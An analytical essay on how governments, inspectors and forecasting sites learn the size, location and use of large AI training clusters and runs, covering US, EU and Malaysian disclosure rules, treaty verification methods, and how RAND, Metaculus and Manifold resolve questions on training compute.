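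New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also had a cost threshold of $100 million of computing at published cloud prices, but the final version replaced it with a test of the developer's revenue. Outsiders would have found a cost threshold hard to apply because rental prices for the same chips differ so much. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits of developers from 2028. An auditor could see a company's training records, but outsiders would benefit only if the published results included them.

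### Rules about clusters and electricity

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the only American rule that required owners to report large clusters as such. It applied to machines at one site with fast network links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, but it did not specify the precision. Reaching that speed takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits. The five largest American sites on Epoch AI's list are all far above both figures. The Commerce Department would have received their locations and speeds, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had finished the detailed reporting rule.

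The EU's energy reporting scheme covers much smaller sites, starting at 500 kW, which is enough for about 240 B200 chips at the 2,088 W per chip calculated earlier. Operators report every year unless their site serves only defence or civil protection. These reports give the authorities each site's actual power capacity, which Epoch AI can usually only estimate. But the authorities publish only totals, and the scheme does not require operators to say who rents the machines or what runs on them.

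Malaysia, which has the largest known site outside the United States, is planning its own disclosure law. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that the law would cover operators, locations and the number of GPUs. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), data centers would also have to report their electricity use, and 55 of the country's 117 approved projects are running.

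Tom's Hardware objected that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips at a site from its power use alone. That is true of an exact count, but analysts came close at Colossus 2 once they knew the type of chip. The Malaysian government would have both the chip count and the power use, and could check one against the other. The duty to declare GPUs would apply only to those under American export controls, according to the trade minister's remarks to The Star, carried in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This is a bigger gap, because Huawei's chips, for example, could go unreported. The government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027.

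### Rules about who rents the chips

American export controls long seemed to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Commerce Department made the first attempt to find out who was renting them in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the definition of "large" to later guidance and has not finalized the rule.

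The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it does physical exports. The House of Representatives has passed it but the Senate has not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)), which could produce tips but not a full count of misuse.

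The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then acted without waiting for Congress. In mid-November it announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries, and the rule took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

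TPP deals with the problem of precision by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800. Therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

TechCrunch estimated the limit at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision, 758 H100s would take about eight and a half months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to cover almost any foreign cluster that could train a large model for a Chinese company. It applies even when a company rents capacity at several linked sites, because data centers that share a workload count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote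 Access* (2026).

The rule requires exporters to keep evidence of how a data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, but companies that rely on the exemption must file with BIS, so the agency also learns something about how the computing is used.

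The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, and the type and number of chips. These reports will give BIS details of the exempt sales that outsiders are trying to work out from customs totals and satellite images.

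This could affect the Nusajaya site, whose users are unknown. If Chinese companies rent more than the threshold there, the operator needs a licence by about 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS should then learn who the customers are, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

Even BIS may have to wait for the information. In late November, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centers' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star that operators had never been required to disclose them and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only the building and power and may not know who uses the chips.

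The rule could also face a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the authority (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It now says that a rule from October 2023 already banned the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this position, and Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable.

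### When the regulator knows and the public does not

Disclosure laws could give officials much better information than the public gets. The European Commission can ask a developer exactly how much computation was used to train a model, while forecasters have to rely on outside estimates. But the Commission's figure is only as reliable as the developer's records unless someone audits them.

The MBSB analyst recommended a secure reporting system so that operators would not have to expose commercial secrets. Companies may also report more fully if their competitors cannot read the reports. But governments could publish much more without naming a customer, such as the total number of AI chips in each country. The EU already does this for data centers' energy use.

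Information can still become public later, as it did through the Supermicro indictment and SpaceX's filings for investors. The proposed China AI Power Report Act would make it routine to publish such information about China. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a yearly, unclassified assessment of China's data centers, chips and computing capacity for three years. The responsible committee approved the House version by 47 votes to 0 in January 2026. The most sensitive findings, which might well include the size and use of particular clusters, could go into a classified annex.

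### How one state could check another

A law works only where a government can enforce it, so if the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would want evidence that did not depend on the other's regulators. Three papers examine how to get that evidence: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the work a state declares is what the state says it is and that the state is doing no other large-scale work, at known or hidden sites.

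| Method | What it can establish | Host's consent needed? | Works today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Location, ownership, size | Yes, except for analysis of customs data | Partly |
| Site inspection | Location, size | Yes | Yes, for counting chips |
| Power monitoring | Size, and an upper limit on use | Yes for meters on site | Only roughly |
| Workload records with partial re-running | Use | Yes | No |
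| Intelligence collection | Potentially any of the four unknowns | No | Yes, with unknown reliability |

**Chip accounting** means tracking chips from the factory to the data center and then to their destruction. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while a training run can be spread over many buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips by serial number and exempting owners of small quantities.

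The main difficulty is accounting for the chips already in use. An inventory needs a reliable starting count, but estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken into China vary widely. Unless China declared those chips, inspectors would have to find them.

**Site inspection** is the simplest method. Inspectors visit a data center, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declared list, and leave cameras or seals to show whether anyone moves the chips. Counting would not take long, because a hundred thousand B200s fill about 1,390 of Nvidia's 72-chip servers. A small team could count the servers and open a random sample.

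Wasil and colleagues draw on several precedents from arms control. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, mainly to count weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear material, and the chemical weapons convention allows inspections at short notice when one country suspects another of a violation. Inspections depend on the host's continued consent, however, and those under New START stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

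Wasil and colleagues say that inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to find out how the chips have been used. Without such logs, an inspection could give a far more accurate chip count than a good satellite estimate, but it would not show how the chips had been used.

**Power monitoring** uses electricity consumption to estimate computation. A state can get data about the local grid from a distance, or inspectors can install meters on site. Wasil and colleagues think that an accurate energy reading should approximate the number of operations reasonably well, but they expect coarse readings to reveal only large violations. A site meter may not show whether chips are training a model or serving users, because it measures only total power and both activities use a lot of it. Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors on individual chips or server racks. Analysts could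 then compare the readings with the power that the declared work should need. One sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of them.

**Workload records** are the only one of these methods designed specifically to show what a cluster is used for. The operator declares every large job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available. To check a training run, inspectors choose random segments and repeat each one on their own trusted computers, starting from the model's parameters at the beginning of the segment. If the result roughly matches the parameters recorded at the end, the segment was probably genuine.

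Inspectors can detect false segments by checking a small sample. If 5% of the segments were false and every false segment failed the test, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). Baker and colleagues warn that a false record might pass a simple test, so inspectors would need further checks that researchers have not finished developing.

The inspectors also need to know how much unexplained chip time they can tolerate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 million chip-hours, so inspectors who have accounted for more than 81% of the total can rule out such a run at that cluster. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, they need to account for more than 98%.

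The task is much harder for a whole country. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would use only 0.7% of China's official computing capacity for September 2026, and monitoring based on power readings is unlikely to be that precise. This fits Baker and colleagues' conclusion that sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements where a small undeclared share would not matter much.

**Intelligence collection** includes human sources, intercepted communications and access to computer systems. It is the only method that might establish all four unknowns without the host's permission. But other countries cannot easily check the evidence, and the agency that collected it may not want to reveal how. Employees can also volunteer information. As a model for rewarding them, Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report securities violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties.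 In one case, three whistleblowers at Merrill Lynch received $83 million.

None of the five methods is designed to measure cost, which matters less to a treaty than capacity and use. Inspectors could estimate cost from a chip count, but the pricing problems described earlier would apply. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that governments monitor large financial transactions for purchases of AI hardware. This could reveal what a buyer paid, but not how the buyer used the chips.

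### Which methods are ready

The three papers agree that inspectors could count chips now and that checking how the chips are used would take more research. They disagree about how much more research is needed and which of the other methods to rely on.

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could start immediately, while the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. But they are optimistic about a secure device that monitors each AI chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues, writing eight months later, agree that some monitoring devices could be added to existing chips, but say the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip. They also list several unsolved problems in analysing the data. Their assessment is more convincing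 on this point because they examine the engineering in more detail.

Power readings are another point of disagreement. Wasil and colleagues focus on estimating computing operations from energy use, which could show whether a site is too large. Scher and Thiergart ask whether power use can distinguish a training run from other work, and consider this difficult when a state is trying to mislead inspectors. Both can be right, because a meter can already help establish a site's size but is much less useful for determining what the site is used for.

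Wasil and colleagues give satellites and heat detection a leading role in finding hidden sites, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods. Scher and Thiergart expect employee interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues say only that these methods are the closest to ready, and that their effectiveness would depend on how many people were involved in a violation and how loyal they were.

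None of the papers reports a test of a full system at a working cluster. Their estimates come from published research, interviews with experts and comparisons with arms control. Baker and colleagues mention a British pilot in which the government's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model without exposing confidential data. The pilot is evidence that part of the technology works between cooperative parties, but a treaty between rivals is a much harder case.

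### The risk to trade and military secrets

The main objection to inspection is that it would reveal too much. A company's model is a file that a thief could copy, and its training methods may be worth billions of dollars. A military has more to lose, because even the location of an important cluster could help an enemy attack it, and a list of the jobs running there could reveal what the armed forces are planning. Governments might reject an agreement for these reasons even if they intended to comply.

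Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no forbidden training run is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors have long worked under similar limits, with escorts from the host country. An agreement could also exempt small clusters and restrict interviewers to agreed questions.

Another option is to have a computer check the secret data and give inspectors only the result. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to either side. The program could report only "pass" or "fail". For location, Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove roughly where they are through how quickly they respond to servers around the world, without revealing an address.

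However, this reply holds only if neither side can tamper with the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the security features of Intel and AMD processors, and they doubt that current AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

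As an alternative to relying on the AI chips themselves, Baker and colleagues propose a small, separate cluster for checking workloads. The inspectors would supply and run its computers, while the host would control the building and everything that left it. Both sides would examine the designs of any sensors in advance, and the host could take some sensors apart to check that they contained nothing extra. This approach seems more practical, but no rival states have yet built such a facility together.

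Encryption and a guarded building are better at protecting trade secrets than military secrets. A company mainly needs to keep its model and code private, which these measures could do. For a military, the existence of a site may be the secret, and an inspector cannot verify a cluster without knowing that it exists. An agreement might therefore have to exclude military sites, as the EU AI Act excludes military systems. That would leave out the clusters that a rival would most want to check.

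### What governments and laboratories agreed to in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announced topics do not include computing capacity or training runs.

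Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in November. In a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same aims for the next talks, in Shenzhen.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said each country would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Such reports could reveal what went wrong with a model, but they would not have to include the amount of computation used to train it or the size of the cluster that ran it.

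The same month, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House in which each promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's account, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), mentions no duty to disclose computing capacity or training runs.

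Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could probably learn how large a training run was, even if their main task was to assess the model's safety. But neither company has promised to publish such figures. Dario Amodei proposed the evaluators as one of three steps, and the next was for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. If companies agreed to limit the size of their training runs, they would need a way to check each other's computing, and the evaluators already working inside them might provide it.

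## How questions about large training runs are settled

Forecasting websites ask people to estimate how likely future events are, including whether anyone will train a model of a given size or cost. The people who settle these questions lack the access that an inspector or an evaluator inside a company would have. They follow resolution criteria, written rules that define a "yes" and name the source used to judge the outcome. That source is usually a developer's statement or an outside estimate, so a very large run can take place without the question resolving "yes".

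### The run and the credit for it

Suppose that a run above some threshold is 95% likely to happen before the deadline. If it happens, there is a 60% chance that the named source will credit it, because many developers are secretive. If it doesn't happen, there is a 2% chance that the source will credit one by mistake. The probability of a "yes" is then:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57

Nearly all of the gap between 95% and 57% comes from runs that happen but don't get credit. Mistaken credits add only a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the run were certain to happen, the probability of a "yes" would be no higher than 60%, the chance that the run gets credit.

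A "no" is also weak evidence about whether the run happened. In this example, 38% of all outcomes are runs that happened but weren't credited, and 4.9% are cases where no run happened and none was credited. After a "no", the chance that the run happened is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.049), or 89%.

### RAND's question about 10^27 FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model at ...* (2025) has the most detailed rules. RAND, an American research organisation, opened the question on 17 September 2025. Forecasters estimate the probability that an American organisation will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, and separately the probability that an organisation from another country will. Both can happen, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. The threshold is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to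 train Grok 4, the largest known run when the question opened.

The main rules are:

- A developer's direct statement about its training computation outranks any outside estimate.
- If a developer releases a model without such a statement, RAND waits for Epoch AI's estimate.
- Epoch AI's confidence ratings have no effect on the result.
- The country is that of the organisation, not of the cluster.
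- The model's publication date in Epoch AI's database must be 31 May 2027 or earlier.
- If new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 FLOP, RAND voids the question.

The question's title refers to training, but its resolution rules depend on publication. If a company finished a qualifying run in March 2027 and released the model in July, the question would resolve "no" even though the event in the title had happened.

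As a fallback, RAND will consult experts or other research organisations, but only if no developer has made a statement and Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates. Epoch AI still maintains its database, so a missing estimate for one model does not meet the second condition. In that case RAND waits, and the rules set no limit on how long.

Grok 4 could trigger the voiding rule. The model came out two months before the question opened, and some people believed at the time that xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP. If xAI now confirmed this, the question would be voided instead of resolving "yes", and forecasters who had been right about how large training runs were becoming would lose their scores.

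A model with developers in two countries could also be hard to classify. RAND tells readers to find American models by filtering the country column for "is exactly" the United States, and other models by filtering it for "none of" the United States. An entry that listed both the United States and Britain would appear under neither filter, and RAND's staff would have to decide which answer it belonged to.

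Forecasts also depend on Epoch AI's counting rules. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, explains that total training compute includes pre-training and fine-tuning and is not adjusted for precision. A developer can therefore reach 10^27 FLOP sooner just by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the consensus on 17 December 2025 as 81% for an American organisation and 55% for one from elsewhere. A question can resolve "yes" only if a qualifying run gets credit, so the 81% implies that forecasters thought at least one qualifying American run was very likely to get it. This is plausible, since several companies could pass the threshold and only one of them needs an estimate.

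The trend suggests that the run itself was the easier part to predict. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the record would pass 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025 and reach about 10^28 by RAND's deadline. But Grok 4 still held the record in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, so either growth had slowed sharply or larger runs had not been credited.

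### Some hard cases

If a government secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and made no statement, the question would resolve "no", because the model would have no publication date and Epoch AI would have nothing to estimate. The same would be true of a larger secret run. Epoch AI has calculated that a national project with the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year for three years, could support a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 120 times RAND's threshold, though a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A leak could change the result if it led Epoch AI to add the model to its database, even with a speculative estimate.

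Metaculus, a forecasting website, has already settled a question about whether thieves would copy an AI model above a certain size. The result, shown among the related questions beside Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many ...*, was "no" for 2026, but an undiscovered theft would presumably have produced the same result. The size threshold is also a little unclear, because Metaculus wrote it as "10e26", which strictly means 10^27, though people often write it when they mean 10^26.

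If a Chinese company trained a qualifying model on rented chips in Malaysia, RAND would count it under the non-American answer, just as if the chips were in Inner Mongolia. A model that an American company trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American. The result is therefore very weak evidence of which countries have the largest clusters. A perfect inventory of the Malaysian site would affect the result only by helping Epoch AI estimate the size of the training run.

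A Chinese company's training computation can sometimes be estimated even if the company discloses nothing. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models for any that scored higher than models known to be just below that threshold. It then estimated their training computation from their scores. It does not use this method for reasoning models, so a secretive company with a new model could still escape an estimate.

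A training run spread over several sites qualifies, because the rules count the computation that went into the model and do not mention clusters. Such runs are no longer unusual. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW network with about 3.7 million chips that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

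Splitting a training run across sites makes the evidence harder to collect. An estimate based on hardware has to include the chips at every site, and leaving out one site could put the total below the threshold. An estimate based on parameter and training token counts avoids this problem, but only if the developer has published both.

### GPT-6 Astra, a model without a published total

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, well before RAND's deadline. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest ...*. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used the chips for pre-training at its Stargate site in Texas. The run was OpenAI's largest training project so far.

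The developer's direct statements are about chips, not computation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who isn't the developer, gave a similar number. PC Gamer's article describes his figure as more than 100,000 server racks, but he must have meant chips, because 100,000 racks with 72 chips each would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than the Texas site could hold.

The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without saying where this comes from. If the range is right, and if OpenAI used 100,000 chips throughout with a peak 8-bit speed of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, it is possible to work out the utilisation that would have taken the run to 10^27 FLOP:

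| Length of run | Utilisation needed at 8 bits | Utilisation needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 26% | 51% |
| 120 days | 19% | 39% |

At the usual 30–50%, Astra would have passed the threshold quite easily with 8-bit arithmetic, but probably not with 16-bit unless the run lasted close to 120 days. Epoch AI's usual assumption of 8-bit training makes it more likely than not that Astra passed. The weakest part of this argument is the length of the run, which comes from one press report.

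Under RAND's rules, none of this settles the question until OpenAI gives a total or Epoch AI publishes an estimate. If Epoch AI estimated Astra's training compute at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the American answer would resolve "yes" as of 3 September 2026, and RAND would drop every forecast made after that date. A forecast of the American answer made in December 2026 may therefore be too late to be scored.

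Epoch AI usually adds major models to its database within two weeks of their release, according to its *Data on AI Models*. But it does not always estimate the computation of the models it adds, and its charts leave out those without an estimate. In Epoch AI's example, a developer's disclosure that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days is enough for a "confident" estimate. OpenAI has disclosed how many chips it used for Astra, but not how long it used them.

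It may be easier to establish that OpenAI's next model has passed the threshold. Huang expects its training run to use 400,000 chips, though Infobae notes that he gave no start date. Even with 16-bit arithmetic at 15% utilisation, that many chips of the same kind would reach about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so Epoch AI could be almost certain of the result without knowing much about the run. The model would count only if OpenAI released it by the end of May 2027.

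### Estimates close to the threshold

Suppose Epoch AI estimates Astra's training computation at 8 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the estimate "confident", which means the 90% interval extends a factor of three in either direction. The estimate is below the threshold of 10^27 FLOP, so Astra does not qualify. But the interval runs from 2.7 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and much of it is above the threshold.

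To find the chance that the true figure is above 10^27, an analyst has to assume a probability distribution, usually a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the estimate of 8 × 10^26. The 90% range extends a factor of three either side of the estimate, which is 0.477 on that scale (the base-10 logarithm of 3). Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, one standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29. The threshold is 0.097 above the estimate (the logarithm of 10/8), or a third of a standard deviation, so the chance that the true figure is above it is about 37%.

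The same calculation for other estimates and ratings gives:

| Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Qualifies? | Chance above 10^27 if "confident" | If "likely" | If "speculative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | No | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 8 × 10^26 | No | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| 1.25 × 10^27 | Yes | 63% | 56% | 54% |
| 2 × 10^27 | Yes | 85% | 69% | 63% |

RAND treats "speculative" and "confident" estimates of twice the threshold alike, although the speculative one is weaker evidence of a qualifying run. The table also shows that the 2% chance of a mistaken credit in the first example is too low for runs close to the threshold. These percentages are based only on the estimate and its rating. An analyst who also knew the size of the developer's clusters could often narrow them.

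According to Our World in Data, an estimate is normally rated "likely" if it is based on a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data center that Epoch AI tracks. An estimate based on a comparison with models of similar ability would be rated "speculative". A satellite-based estimate of a site's power could therefore help to settle RAND's question, though such estimates are subject to error.

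### How Metaculus settled its questions

Metaculus has asked about the largest training runs for several years, and its results show how much depends on the wording and the source.

The Metaculus question *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following ...* (2023) opened in June 2023 and covers four years. By October 2024, Metaculus had settled one year at $178 million. That year was almost certainly 2023, the only calendar year to have ended since the question opened. The median forecast had been $128 million, and half of the forecasts lay between $60 million and $214 million, so the forecasts were reasonably accurate. The other three years were still open. In November 2025, the figure 734 appeared beside the question's title, which could have been a result for 2024 or the latest forecast.

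It is unclear how Metaculus arrived at $178 million. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortised cost at $40 million, and their rental-price method would give only about half of Metaculus's figure. Whoever settled the question probably used another source or a broader definition of cost.

The choice of definition can change who looks like a good forecaster. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected the computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Experts expected $60 million, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of five compared with Metaculus's figure for the previous year, but almost right compared with the amortised cost of GPT-4. Some superforecasters had argued that training costs had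 been stuck at around $10 million for several years and that a shortage of data would keep models small.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training ...* (2021) asked how much computation the largest training run would have used by various dates. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Metaculus settled the question for two of the dates, at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days (2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP). The first figure is close to the published one for Google's PaLM, and the second is about a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so both probably came from published figures or estimates of this kind.

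It is unclear how well the crowd did on this question, because two versions of the page show different results. One version shows a median forecast of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days and a result of 321,000, which would make the crowd wrong by a factor of 19. Another version from Metaculus shows the same forecast but a result of 13,500, which would make the forecast a good one. The question closed to new forecasts in March 2025, more than five years before its scheduled resolution at the end of 2030.

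A newer Metaculus question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large ...* (2022), is better worded because it is about the highest estimate rather than the highest true figure. Runs without an estimate don't count, so nobody has to decide whether they took place. However, the last part of the question is not due to be resolved until April 2124, and few sources are likely to keep publishing for a century.

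Metaculus resolved *Amplified forecasting*, a question about training computation before 2030, as "ambiguous". The question was what an individual, identified as Buck, would predict after becoming better informed, so no amount of information about training runs could have settled it. Metaculus most likely ruled it ambiguous because Buck never gave a usable prediction. The ruling therefore does not show that questions about training computation are impossible to settle.

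Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained ...* (2024) is the clearest example of a question losing the source meant to settle it. Forecasters gave a 90% probability that the government would determine, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that would have made developers report such models. The date strongly suggests that the revocation was the reason. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which was well above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate. The forecasters had been right that such a model would be trained, but the agency that was supposed to confirm it no longer had that task.

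### A billion-dollar run

Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money and the price of a share serves as a probability. Its question *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute ...* is due to be settled on 31 December 2026. In May 2026 the market's probability was 55%, but there appeared to have been little or no trading, so the figure is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

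The question resolves "yes" only if a single training run cost more than $1 billion in computing. The total for a research programme does not count. The rules accept a disclosure by the developer, a credible estimate in an academic paper, or a calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP total and market prices for chip-hours. They also accept published estimates "at face value" if the source is credible, but do not specify which sources qualify. Subscriber-only analyst reports do not count.

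Astra could resolve this question either way. Infobae estimates the cost of the run at $500 million to $1 billion, using rental prices of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The exact product at the top of both ranges is:

100,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $3.50 = $1.008 billion

That passes the threshold by less than 1%. A 90-day run would pass only if the price were at least $4.63 an hour. At Nebius's public rate of $8.50 an hour in October 2026, either run would cost far more than $1 billion, but the earlier worked example, with the same number of chips for 90 days, had an amortised cost of less than half a billion. Under Manifold's rules, cost "includes GPU-hours, not just OpEx", but it is unclear whether this means a rental price or some share of the purchase price. It is also unclear whether the market price is the one during the run or the one on the day the question resolves. B200 rents more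 than doubled in 2026, so the choice of date alone could decide the result.

Epoch AI's calculation can't be done for Astra because it requires a FLOP total that OpenAI has not disclosed. For some other models, it could be circular. Epoch AI sometimes estimates computation from a known training cost by working out how many operations that money could buy. Multiplying the result by the price of a chip-hour would return the original cost.

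In the comments on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?*, traders disagreed over whether salaries, data and test runs counted towards the cost. One pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said GPT-4 cost over $100 million without specifying what that included. Another Manifold market, about experiments run by AI systems, avoids much of this ambiguity by specifying the rental price of the hardware for a single run and excluding labour, facility overheads and data purchases.

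### Better wording and what it costs

The easiest way to improve questions about large training runs is to define their terms precisely. A question about computation should specify whether the total includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of an earlier base model, and a question about cost should specify the price and its date. Longer rules discourage casual forecasters, however. They also can't make a developer publish anything, so they don't change the chance that a correct forecast is credited.

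Question writers could replace the single threshold with ranges, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and 10^27 to 10^28. This works fairly well for a "confident" estimate in the middle of a range, because the chance that the true figure lies in another range is about 8%. For a "likely" estimate, the chance is 41%. Ranges don't reduce the risk of settling a question wrongly when the estimate is near a boundary. A site could instead settle questions in proportion to the evidence, so that the "confident" estimate of 8 × 10^26 would settle as 37% "yes". Forecasters would find this harder to follow, and regulators whose laws use a fixed threshold would still want to know whether a model is above or below it.

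RAND could use a fallback source whenever Epoch AI has not published an estimate within, say, 90 days of a model's release, and not only if Epoch AI stops work altogether. However, an independent source is hard to find. Our World in Data's chart, for example, uses Epoch AI's figures. An independent source might also count training differently, and forecasters would then have to guess which source RAND would use.

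A panel of experts could weigh evidence that isn't in any database, such as Astra's chip count, the likely length of the run and the power at the Texas site. RAND already has this option as a fallback. However, experts cost money, and many of the best-qualified people work for the developers or for Epoch AI. Forecasters would also have to predict the panel's opinion, which is a milder form of the problem with the question about Buck. A forecasting site could reduce this problem by naming the panel in advance and publishing each member's probability.

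Settling a question later allows more evidence to come out. SpaceX's stock market filing revealed the number of chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 long after analysts had begun counting its chillers. But OpenAI still has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, more than three years after the model's release, so a delay of one or two years would often produce no new evidence. Waiting also delays forecasters' scores, and a source may disappear before it is needed, as the American government's reporting rule did.

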